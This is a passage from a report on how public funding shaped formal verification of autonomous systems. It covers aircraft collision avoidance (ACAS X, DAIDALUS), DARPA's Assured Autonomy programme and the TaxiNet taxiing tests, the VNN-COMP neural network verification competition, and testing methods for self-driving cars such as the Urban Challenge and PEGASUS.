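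The developers traced much of the problem to poor estimates of the time until the aircraft would meet, and began improving that part of the system. According to the 2016 article, they had also found a very similar "do not climb" error on their own through simulation, so at least one of the real faults the proof revealed would probably have been found without it. The proof's more distinctive contribution was a set of difficult cases, which the researchers turned into stress tests for the full system.

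Jeannin and colleagues called their check of the table a thorough test, not a verification, because ACAS X also interpolates between neighbouring entries and they had not checked the interpolated values. They assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight and has no collision avoidance system of its own. They also left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for instance near the ground. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014), a complementary NASA-funded study, applied probabilistic verification to tasks agreed with the ACAS X team.

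By 2015 the researchers were discussing with the developers how to build the safe regions into ACAS X. One option was a monitor that would replace any unsafe advisory with a safe one, much like the run-time assurance designs for other aircraft. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) later used the ACAS X proofs as a test case for changing a verified model without proving everything again.

### Approved in 2020, still optional in 2026

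RTCA, a private American organisation, writes many of the technical standards that the FAA relies on. Its committees include manufacturers, airlines, officials and researchers. RTCA published the standard for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, in 2018, and the FAA approved a corresponding technical standard order in 2020. The order also covered ACAS Xo, a version for special operations such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where the early design had performed badly. A technical standard order sets the requirements that manufacturers' equipment must meet for approval, but does not require airlines to install it.

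Pressure to do so came from another accident in January 2025, when an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. Among its 50 recommendations, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new aircraft that must currently carry TCAS, and to have it fitted to existing ones. It also wanted helicopters in the busiest airspace to carry ACAS Xr, but RTCA had not finished the standard for that version.

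In its current form, ACAS Xa might not have prevented the accident. Like TCAS, it suppresses advisories close to the ground, and the aircraft collided at about 300 feet. The NTSB asked the FAA to study whether the system could safely issue advisories at lower heights. The published proofs can't settle this because they leave out the adjustments for height above ground.

Under the House of Representatives' bill, a rule for airliners could take four years. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), the bill gives an advisory committee one year to make recommendations, the FAA 18 months to propose a rule, and another 18 months to finalize it. Airlines would then have until a later deadline to install the equipment. NTSB staff were concerned about this timeline and feared that the bill was prescriptive enough to hinder the introduction of ACAS Xa.

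In December 2026, House and Senate negotiators agreed to put a different technology, ADS-B In, into cockpits by the end of 2031 (Daleo, 2026, *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*). It receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast and warns the pilot about nearby traffic. Simulations had shown that it could have alerted pilots 59 seconds before the Potomac collision, according to AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*. At the time of the deal, 47 of the NTSB's 50 recommendations were still open.

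### A definition of "well clear"

Pilots have a legal duty to see other aircraft and stay "well clear" of them, and for decades they judged for themselves what that meant. A drone has no pilot on board to look out of the window, so engineers needed a definition a computer could apply.

RTCA's drone committee settled on one that combines distance and time. For drones en route, two aircraft are no longer well clear if three things are true at once. Their heights differ by 450 feet or less, they would pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally on their present courses, and they are either already within 4,000 feet or will be close within 35 seconds. For aircraft at a horizontal distance r, approaching at a speed s, the committee measures that time as

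(r² − D²)/(rs), with D = 4,000 feet.

When the aircraft are 20,000 feet apart and closing at 500 feet per second, this gives 38.4 seconds, so they are still well clear. At 18,000 feet apart, it gives 34.2 seconds, and they are no longer well clear.

Before the committee chose, several definitions were in play. Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia proposed three properties that any sound definition should have, and proved them for a family of definitions in PVS, a proof assistant (a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument). NASA described them as follows:

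- **Inclusion.** With suitable thresholds, the well-clear zone is larger than the zone in which TCAS reacts. A drone that stays well clear should therefore not set off alarms in an airliner.
- **Symmetry.** Both aircraft always reach the same verdict on whether they are well clear.
- **Local convexity.** If neither aircraft manoeuvres, they lose well-clear status during at most one unbroken period. Otherwise a warning could vanish and return although nobody had changed course.

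An expert panel advising on the definition accepted all three as necessary conditions, which helped it discard two of the three candidates. The ACAS X researchers used proof to check a nearly finished product against a specification, whereas those at Langley used it to choose the specification, which is much easier to change before manufacturers have built anything. Using proof this way also addresses the weakness that the hackers exposed in HACMS, where the proofs held but some of the specifications were wrong.

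DAIDALUS (Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems) applies the chosen definition. It detects whether two aircraft will lose well-clear status, shows the remote pilot which manoeuvres would avoid this, and decides how urgent the alert should be. According to NASA, Langley's researchers proved in PVS that these three algorithms meet their specifications, and released Java and C++ versions as open-source software. The predictions assume that neither aircraft manoeuvres, and at first the software made little allowance for sensor errors. Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle later added a way to handle these errors, described in *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*.

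RTCA published its detect-and-avoid standard, DO-365, in 2017, with NASA's DAIDALUS software in an appendix as the reference implementation. A manufacturer can write its own software and compare the output with that of DAIDALUS, or start from NASA's code. This counts as transfer to a standard under the definition used for the other cases.

Use in products is harder to document. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper drone, began developing a traffic display for remote pilots in 2009, and Aerospace America reported that the display's guidance builds on Langley's mathematics for preventing conflicts. That work started years before DO-365, so it is evidence that the company used the underlying theory, but not necessarily DAIDALUS itself. NASA has built the software into its own research system for small drones and tested a related cockpit tool in flight. The open licence lets companies use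 the code without reporting it, so there may be more users than the public record shows.

### Why the results had somewhere to go

The FAA paid for the design of ACAS X and the proofs about it, and had the power to approve the result. Jeannin and colleagues could therefore work with the real table and discuss its faults with the people who could fix them. A university team with only an NSF grant would have had trouble getting the table or that access, although an NSF grant did pay for the basic proof technology. The FAA also kept the same people in charge for longer than DARPA, where a programme manager would have left after about five years. In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues thanked Neal Suchy for leading the ACAS X project. Ten years later he was still the agency's TCAS manager, and presented a simulation of the Potomac collision that used a prototype of ACAS Xr, according to FlightGlobal.

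According to Jeannin and colleagues, aircraft became a favourite subject for verification partly because "no collision" is a clear requirement. But "well clear" was a matter of judgement until a committee defined it numerically, so public research can produce a precise requirement where none existed. Even for airliners, the proofs covered only the part of the requirement that was easy to state. Designers still use trial and discussion to judge how heavily to penalise a needless alert.

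NASA's researchers could bring their work directly into the standards because they helped write them. Dutle (2024), in *Formal Methods in the Field Air*, counted more than 20 civil aviation standards and guidelines that his branch at Langley had contributed to. One of them, DO-333, sets out how a manufacturer can use proofs as evidence when seeking approval for aircraft software. If the researchers had only published papers, committee members would have had to find the theorems and work out why they mattered.

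DAIDALUS is better evidence than ACAS X that verification itself made a difference, because the proofs helped determine which definition was kept. The FAA might well have approved ACAS X without any theorem, based on its simulations and flight tests.

A sceptic could reply that few other technologies have a regulator that also funds the design, or a failure that can be defined in one sentence. Aviation also had accidents that prompted action. Congress acted on TCAS after the Cerritos collision, thirty years after a collision over the Grand Canyon had started the search for such a system, and the NTSB called for mandatory ACAS X only after the Potomac crash. Where failures are rarer or harder to trace to a cause, a finished standard could stay optional for even longer.

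The timescale also supports the sceptic. Langley's researchers were publishing proofs on avoiding aircraft conflicts by 2005, twelve years before DO-365. Lincoln Laboratory described the method behind ACAS X in a January 2010 report, and almost 17 years later no American rule requires an airliner to carry it. Proof was not the main cause of the delay; checking the entire ACAS X table took eight days. A new system must work alongside thousands of TCAS units around the world, and airlines have little reason to replace equipment that is still legal. But a government that funds verification in the hope of safer products must still plan for those years.

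## Neural networks: DARPA's Assured Autonomy and the verification competitions

Auto GCAS, ACAS X and DAIDALUS all follow formulas or tables that engineers can inspect. During the 2010s, designers of autonomous machines increasingly gave tasks such as finding the centreline of a runway to neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples. Nobody can tell from a network's weights what it will do with a new image. In August 2017 DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a programme on this problem. A few months earlier, researchers had found a way to prove statements about small networks, and from 2020 they compared their tools in an annual competition.

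### Continual assurance

DARPA (2017) argued that road and flight trials could not settle whether such machines are safe, because they would take millions of runs and perhaps decades. It wanted "continual assurance" instead, in which engineers gather provisional evidence while designing a system, then keep checking and updating that evidence while the system operates. The programme manager, Sandeep Neema (2017), called such provisional findings "conditional evidence" in his opening brief, *Assured Autonomy*. For example, tests might show that a network finds the runway in daylight, but that evidence counts only while an onboard check confirms that it is light outside.

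Neema stated the goal as a way "to guarantee safety properties in adversarial environments". He divided the work into four parts. Three covered design tools, monitors, and the assurance case, which is the chain of reasoning that leads from evidence to a claim of safety. The fourth supplied vehicles and test problems, and DARPA did not let the companies that won this part also win the research contracts. The brief included targets for three phases lasting four years in all:

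| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the system that the tools can handle | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learning-enabled components | 1–2, simple | 2–4, medium | 4–6, complex |
| Extra computing for monitors | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Physical trials needed, compared with 2017 | a tenth | a hundredth | a thousandth |

Neema offered these figures only as illustrations and asked each team to propose its own measures, much as the NSF had done.

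By January 2020 the teams had finished the first phase, and DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) described one problem each for air, land and sea. Boeing worked with the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT on aircraft that taxi by themselves. HRL Laboratories and an Army vehicle centre equipped a small military buggy with a verified method for telling ground from obstacles. Northrop Grumman, Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania had an underwater vehicle inspect equipment on the seabed without a map.

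### The aircraft that lost the centreline

Boeing's experimental taxiing system, TaxiNet, uses a camera on the aircraft's right wing. A neural network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A conventional controller uses these two estimates to steer. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

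*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a taxiing network that takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, and has more than two million adjustable parameters. Engineers could not yet rely on formal methods for such components, according to Cofer's slides on Collins Aerospace's part of the work, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020).

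The Berkeley team therefore searched for failures instead of trying to prove that there were none. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) connected their toolkit, VerifAI, to a flight simulator and varied the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position. Boeing did not tell them which images it had used for training, so they could not target gaps in the training data. Because they started the aircraft up to 8 metres from the centreline, they relaxed the requirement to give it 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres. It then had to stay within that distance for the rest of the 30-second run.

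TaxiNet met the relaxed requirement in 55.2 per cent of more than 4,000 random runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1 per cent. The researchers then repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates. Every run succeeded, so the network had caused the failures, not the steering.

Plots of the results suggested three causes. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning, and it veered off where another runway crossed the first and interrupted the painted lines. It also did badly on clear afternoons, even though the runway was bright and easy to see. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon problem disappeared.

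The team retrained the network on the same number of images from a wider range of conditions. With the best version, the aircraft met the requirement in 83 per cent of runs and left the runway in 0.6 per cent. The test was harsher than ordinary taxiing, since some runs began with the nose 30 degrees off course, but leaving the runway about once in 170 runs is still far from safe. The new version also kept failing at the runway crossing until the team added extra examples of it. This is a good result for systematic testing, but it doesn't guarantee that the network is safe.

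Collins Aerospace tried to keep the aircraft safe even when the neural network performed badly. Its engineers used the run-time assurance pattern from the ASTM standard, with three independent estimates of the distance from the centreline. One integrated the speed measured by satellite navigation, another detected the painted line with conventional image processing, and the third used inertial sensors when the others were unavailable. The monitor selected the most reliable estimate and commanded the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to recover, which avoided some needless stops on the runway.

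To test the monitor, the engineers trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Cofer showed the monitor intervening both times, but gave no failure rates to compare with Berkeley's. In a live test on a small aircraft, the teams' safety methods steered it around an obstacle and stopped it when someone obscured the camera. DARPA said the technology still needed important work before anyone could deploy it.

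Cofer himself raised the main doubt about this approach, which is whether engineers can always define a monitor and a backup that are simpler to verify than the network. They could for taxiing, because satellite navigation and a painted line also show where the aircraft is. A network that recognises people in photographs often has no such independent check.

Other researchers simplified the network instead. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) replaced TaxiNet with a table of probabilities for mistaking one position for another, and used the table to analyse the whole system. The result depends on how well those probabilities match the network's errors on the images the aircraft will encounter. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) started with the rest of the system and worked out what the network must get right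 for the system to be safe.

In the second phase, Boeing trained a network to plan a path around another aircraft. The network flew on a Cessna Caravan in Washington state in 2021. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) reported success in 98 per cent of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. Most of the failures began with the aircraft already too close together. The paper concluded that the planner needed a safety layer.

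This network, the learned part of a system that Boeing had built for flight, was small enough to verify, with two hidden layers of 256 units. Engineers analysed it with Marabou, a successor to the first practical network verifier. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reported that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, as it should. But the analysis also revealed a dangerous fault, because the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

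### What DARPA listed at the end

The abstract of *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, a later, undated DARPA brief, lists what the programme had produced: an architecture and toolbox for assurance, a community of researchers and practitioners, workshops, publications, and a competition for verifying neural networks. It does not mention guarantees in adversarial environments or progress against the numerical targets of 2017.

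The comparison is slightly unfair, because a list of products reads differently from a goal. *Assured Autonomy*, DARPA's web page for the programme, had promised publicly available tools, so the toolbox was part of the plan. DARPA released it through the online hub that the NSF had funded for researchers in cyber-physical systems, and planned a second release through the Pentagon's AI centre. The community and the competition also help researchers work on the problem, but they do not assure any particular vehicle.

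DARPA's official goal did not change. *Assured Autonomy*, a May 2022 notice from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, repeated the definition of continual assurance almost word for word. By then William Martin had replaced Neema as project lead. Other researchers used the results most directly, and the competition kept their tools in use after the programme's planned end in 2022.

### Proving something about a network

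Most tools in that competition combine two operations, bounding and splitting. A very small network is enough to show how they work. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which leave a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Take a network with one input x, between 0 and 2, and the output

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

Suppose that safety requires y ≤ 1.5 for every x in that range.

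The quickest method bounds each unit separately. When x is between 0 and 2, ReLU(x) is also between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) is between 0 and 1. These bounds put y between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. Because 2 is more than 1.5, the requirement remains unproved. This does not show a fault, because no single x makes the first term 2 and the second term 0.

Splitting removes some of this imprecision. The second unit changes behaviour at x = 1, so a verifier can treat the two sides separately:

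- For x from 0 to 1, the second unit gives zero and y = x, which lies between 0 and 1.
- For x from 1 to 2, both units pass their input on and y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

So y always lies between 0 and 1, which proves the requirement. The x in the second case cancels only because the verifier kept the formulas. If it had split the range but recorded only an interval for each unit, it would have got 1 to 2 for the first unit and 0 to 1 for the second. Those intervals still allow a difference as large as 2, so the proof would fail again.

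A better bound can sometimes avoid the split. For any slope α between 0 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) is at least α(x − 1). It follows that

y ≤ x − α(x − 1).

With α = 0, the right-hand side reaches 2. With α = 1, it equals 1 for every x, which completes the proof in one step. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition in 2025 and 2026, adjusts such slopes automatically, and the α in its name refers to them. It splits only where the improved bounds are still too loose, and runs many of these calculations in parallel on graphics processors.

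Splitting takes a lot of computation on large networks. With 300 undecided ReLU units, a verifier could face 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. The general problem is NP-complete, so researchers do not expect any method to be fast on every network. In practice, fixing a few units often settles most of the others. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found that after splitting on about a tenth of the units, they could often ignore the rest.

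### The ACAS Xu networks

Reluplex made this kind of proof practical for networks ten times larger than before. Katz and colleagues at Stanford developed it by adapting the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex lets the input and output of a ReLU unit be temporarily inconsistent, corrects them, and splits the unit into two cases only after several corrections. An Intel grant helped fund the work, which appeared six months before DARPA announced its programme.

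The researchers needed realistic networks and found them in ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X. Its lookup table took more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft computers. An earlier project had trained 45 small networks, which together took under three megabytes, to imitate the table. Each has 300 ReLU units in six layers. The five inputs give the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs score the possible instructions, which are to turn weakly or strongly to either side or to do nothing.

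Katz and his co-authors wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires a network to advise a strong right turn if an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Two others forbid it from reporting "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. For each property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. If it shows that none exists, the property holds.

Reluplex settled 166 combinations of network and property in about ten days of computing, and ran out of time on five more. The property about the strong right turn took over five hours for one network, and another took two days. In the 2026 competition, tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations. Three tools solved every one, each in at most six hours in total, including the cases on which Reluplex had run out of time. The newer tools had graphics processors, so better algorithms account for only part of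 the improvement.

Some of the properties that tools solve are unimportant. One required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the intruder is far away and slow. In 2017 it failed on 35 networks, which were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, and the designers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable. Those 35 cases are still in the competition and make up most of the 47 violations that tools can find there. Another violation was more useful because it exposed a disagreement between the network and the original table. Engineers had also seen this disagreement in simulation and planned to correct it by retraining.

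Even if all ten properties held, they would not prove that two aircraft stay apart. Katz and his co-authors suggested combining their method with the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues worked out for ACAS X, so that a proof could cover how the aircraft fly as well as what the networks advise. They also conceded that rounding errors could in principle cause Reluplex to give wrong answers.

The networks appear never to have entered service. Katz and his co-authors called them an early prototype. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* describes the ACAS X family as using lookup tables and says that researchers are exploring networks for small aircraft with little storage. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* adds that nobody could certify such a network for an aircraft without verifying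 it exhaustively. Verification researchers have spent nine years measuring the speed of their tools on a component whose users already had a working alternative. The networks were useful as a benchmark because they were public, small and plausibly important.

### How the competitions work

Researchers run two main competitions. ARCH-COMP, which began in 2017, covers whole control systems and has a category for those with neural networks. VNN-COMP, which began in 2020, mostly covers a single pass through a network. For the taxiing aircraft, VNN-COMP entrants could check whether the network gives nearly the same position for every slightly altered version of one image, while ARCH-COMP entrants could calculate where the aircraft might be after many rounds of processing an image and steering.

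The second question is closer to what a passenger cares about, but errors accumulate. If the bounds on the aircraft's position grew by 10 per cent at each step, they would be about 17 times as wide after 30 steps, and the verifier might report a possible accident even though the aircraft would stay on the runway. ARCH-COMP's organisers call it a friendly competition and report results by category.

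VNN-COMP is more like a tournament. Anyone can propose a benchmark, which is a set of networks, properties and time limits totalling about six hours. The competing teams then vote, and a benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of them want it, or the extended track if at least one does. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Teams have to choose their settings before they see the final test cases (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*).

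A tool earns 10 points for proving a property or finding a real violation, earns nothing if it gives no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. In 2026 a tool called ACT solved 65 of 72 problems about distorted images of digits but got the other seven wrong, which left it with minus 400 points and a scaled score of zero.

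The competition grew quickly between its last two editions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers seven tools and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems. The 2026 winner solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, or 94 per cent.

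The largest network listed has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. It is an image classifier that has been in the competition since 2022, so the maximum network size has not grown much lately. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty, because some problems for this network allow only one pixel to change. Large language models have more than a thousand times as many parameters as this classifier.

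Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude Code write Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, over two months. Writing a good verifier used to take a research group years. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems and had no wrong answers, while α,β-CROWN had one. The competition's scoring and checking let people judge Vibecheck's performance without having to trust the code's author.

### Bugs, guesses and proofs

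Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs, and two benchmarks exist mainly to catch them. One turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks. The other, SoundnessBench, contains violations placed where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them, so any tool that claims a proof there is wrong. In 2026 eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Most of these errors came from Agate, a new tool whose author traced them to a last-minute bug and fixed it. Users might have found such faults much later without a shared test.

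The organisers also found a fault in their own rules. In earlier years they had allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke the input limits very slightly, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 they required counterexamples to satisfy the original input limits exactly, and kept a small tolerance only for the network's output.

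A more serious weakness is that tools do not have to show a proof. If a tool reports that a property holds, the organisers count the answer as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, an entry from India, benefits from this rule. It samples many inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it has found no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. In 2026 SobolBox got full marks on one benchmark this way and 84 out of 100 on ACAS Xu.

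The penalty makes guessing worthwhile only for a tool that is right more than 93.75 per cent of the time, since one mistake cancels 15 correct answers. But on the benchmark where SobolBox got full marks, 59 of the 60 properties hold, so a program that printed "holds" every time would have earned 590 points and lost 150, for a score of 73 out of 100. SobolBox did worse on a benchmark about generated images, where two mistakes cancelled 19 correct answers. The scores therefore measure how often a tool is right, which is related to, but different from, whether it has a proof. Ladner and colleagues want to require checkable proofs eventually.

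### Who chooses the problems

Critics can argue that researchers choose problems because their tools can handle them, and the proposers' own descriptions offer considerable support for this. A benchmark on database software uses one larger network in place of a tree of networks because tools did not support the tree. The benchmark for transformers, the type of network behind language models, uses only two or three layers and swaps a standard component for one that is easier to verify. The object-detection benchmark replaces most of a well-known detector with a much smaller network. In a benchmark on robot vision, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

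Even the taxiing problem returned in a simpler form, in a benchmark that puts a generative network in front of an aircraft controller. The input is four numbers instead of an image, two for the aircraft's position and two for variations in the scene. Nine tools solved all 60 problems. Their results cover only images that the generator can produce, so they would not cover a shadow that it never learned to generate.

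Another benchmark concerns chatbots that must disclose that they are machines when asked. A language model converts each question into a list of numbers, and a separate network of about 4,000 parameters recognises whether the user is asking if the chatbot is a machine. The verifier checks this small network. A proof shows that it recognises every point in a box around known questions and their rewordings. The proof does not cover the chatbot's reply or rewordings that fall outside the box.

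The voting rule also favours familiar problems. In 2026 the competition introduced a richer specification language, which can express comparisons between two networks, for instance. All four benchmarks that existed only in the new language went to the extended track, where only six tools scored. Teams may have voted against them for other reasons, but they had an obvious interest in problems their tools could already read.

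The field is so small that the same people fill several roles. Six of the nine organisers who wrote the 2026 report also entered a tool, and the team behind α,β-CROWN proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track. This overlap need not make the results dishonest, because the organisers publish the problems, results and evaluation software. But each benchmark counts equally, however many problems it contains, so the choice of benchmarks can affect the ranking.

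The charge is only half right, because proposers also remove easy cases. The α,β-CROWN team left out images that its own basic method could already verify. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University built a benchmark partly from problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds, and in 2026 the winner solved only 38 of the 60. The typical benchmark therefore contains hard examples of a kind of problem that the tools already accept. Testing on such examples is a sensible way to improve a tool, but it gives little evidence of how the tools would handle a network that an engineer wanted to put in a vehicle.

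The statistician David Donoho argued in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024) that fields advance fastest when researchers share data and code and compete on a common task. VNN-COMP meets these conditions, and verification times on ACAS Xu fit his argument. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), Bernard Koch and David Peterson traced AI benchmarks to American government funders in the late 1980s, who wanted measurable progress after earlier research had disappointed them. Koch and Peterson thought benchmarks brought rapid advances but discouraged researchers from exploring methods that would not immediately raise a score.

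VNN-COMP shows some of that narrowing. The best tools in both 2025 and 2026 combined fast linear bounds with splitting, and several newer ones build directly on the CROWN methods. That could just mean the approach works best. Proposers also reshaped their networks to fit, which is stronger evidence because it affects which questions researchers ask as well as how they answer them.

The organisers and participants know about many of these problems. Kaulen entered a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, partly to find benchmarks that no longer separate good tools from basic ones. It solved 46 per cent of the regular problems. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University complained that many old problems were too easy or too hard, and wrote a program that makes a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. Ladner and colleagues proposed fixed benchmarks for measuring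 progress from year to year, less tuning of tools to particular problems, and stricter checks for wrong answers, though none of these changes would give a vote to the people who operate aircraft or cars.

Companies can still propose problems, and Collins Aerospace proposed some using networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. Seven tools solved all 62 problems in 2026. Collins also used this example in a 2023 project with the European aviation regulator on using formal methods as evidence for certification. Cofer listed several of the competition's tools among the methods that could help a manufacturer get a network approved. He limited this to networks that take a few well-defined sensor readings as inputs, and expected networks that interpret images, like the one in TaxiNet, to remain too complex for the highest levels of assurance.

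## Self-driving cars: what the industry adopted instead of proofs

Self-driving cars are the largest civilian market for autonomous machines. They depend on neural networks to interpret camera images, and companies have put them on public roads without proving them safe. Developers rely mainly on test drives, simulation, written safety arguments and crash statistics. The industry's best-known formal rule concerns the distance a car keeps from other traffic. Public funding, starting with a race, shaped several of these methods.

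### What the Urban Challenge rewarded

On 3 November 2007 DARPA held the Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles at a former air force base in Victorville, California. DARPA had announced it as a simulated military supply mission in which vehicles had to complete a 60-mile urban course safely in under six hours. A prize, unlike a grant or a contract, lets the funder see the machine work before choosing whom to pay.

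DARPA invited 35 of the 89 teams that applied to eight days of qualifying tests and admitted 11 to the final, where the robots shared the roads with professional drivers in 30 ordinary cars. The teams received a map two days before the start and their list of checkpoints only five minutes before. Six vehicles finished. Elapsed time and traffic infractions decided the ranking, and Carnegie Mellon's car, Boss, won the $2 million first prize.

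According to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007), 150 DARPA officials judged the races using the California Driver Handbook. The handbook served as the specification, and because people interpreted it, nobody had to translate its rules into a form a computer could check. The contest rewarded good driving on one course on one day. Teams submitted technical papers to enter, but they earned no credit in the ranking for evidence that their cars would behave well on other roads.

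The contest influenced industry mostly through people. When Google started its self-driving project, later Waymo, in 2009, Sebastian Thrun of the Stanford team first hired only Urban Challenge alumni, according to New Equipment Digest. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010) counted eight people with ties to the university in a group of about 15, and reported that Google's cars used many of the same kinds of sensors as Boss. Kyle Vogt, who co-founded Waymo's rival Cruise, had worked as a student on a self-driving pickup for DARPA's 2004 desert race, according to Shift Magazine (2019).

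Route Fifty's *Engines of change* (2007) reported that Velodyne, a maker of stereo equipment, invented a laser sensor for its own entry in the 2005 race and sold it to teams in 2007.

### Why Alice got stuck in an intersection

Caltech's entry, a Ford van called Alice, failed in the qualifying tests. Fifty students and researchers had spent 15 months building and testing it, according to Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013). It had driven more than 300 miles by itself, and the team had simulated it extensively. But while turning left into traffic, it strayed from its planned path and began stopping and starting in the middle of the intersection.

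Three sensible features had interacted badly. To protect the steering, Alice limited how sharply it turned at low speed. A safety program braked whenever the van strayed too far from its path, and a planner then drew a new path from the van's new position. At the intersection, Alice was moving too slowly to follow a sharp turn, so it strayed and braked. This slowed it further, and the planner then drew an even sharper turn.

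Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues, in *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*, analysed the fault mathematically afterwards. In their model, the steering angle cannot exceed δv, where v is the speed and δ is a constant. For a vehicle whose axles are a distance L apart, the tightest possible turn has a radius of

R = L / tan(δv).

With L = 3.5 metres and δ = 0.1, two of the plotted values, Alice can turn within a radius of about 11 metres at 3 metres per second. At 1 metre per second it needs 35 metres, far too much for a street corner, so braking, which usually makes a car safer, left the van unable to make the turn.

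They proved that the van stays within a fixed distance of its path if the planner includes a sharp turn only after a straight long enough for the van to settle onto its path, and the safety program brakes only above a minimum speed. Allowing sharper turns raises that minimum speed. The team had never worked out this trade-off, so it had allowed both sharp turns and braking at low speed.

The Alice case is good evidence that a proof can expose a fault that ordinary testing misses, but the researchers already knew where to look. Alice ran 48 programs, and *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Vehicle System* reports that checking the entire vehicle at once was infeasible, so its components had to be checked separately. A team choosing components before the race could easily have picked the wrong ones. Each part of Alice had been tested against informal assumptions about the others, so Mitra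 and colleagues drew the more practical lesson that engineers should write down everything a component's surroundings might do.

### PEGASUS and the traffic jam

Test driving is also an impractical way to measure the risk of the most serious accidents. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles. A company would need roughly 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its self-driving fleet has a lower death rate. A major software change could then make much of that evidence outdated.

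Germany helped pay for research on an alternative. The PEGASUS project ran from January 2016 to June 2019 on a budget of €34.5 million, including €16.3 million from the federal economics ministry, according to BASt, the country's highway research institute. Its 17 partners included Audi, BMW, Daimler, Opel, Volkswagen, Bosch and Continental, so the carmakers helped to write the method they would later use. The partners used the example of a "highway chauffeur", a system that drives on motorways at up to 130 km/h while the driver does something else.

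The PEGASUS method assesses automated driving by scenarios rather than by miles driven. In *PEGASUS Method for Assessment of Highly Automated Driving Function*, Thomas Form of Volkswagen explained it using the example of a traffic jam. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as a car approaching slow traffic on a three-lane motorway, on a curve, in summer rain. A logical scenario gives each quantity a range, and a concrete scenario picks one value from each range so that it can be run as a test.

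| Quantity | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 80–130 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Distance to the jam | 50–300 m | 200 m |
| Speed of the jam | 0–30 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Rainfall | 0.1–10 mm/h | 2 mm/h |

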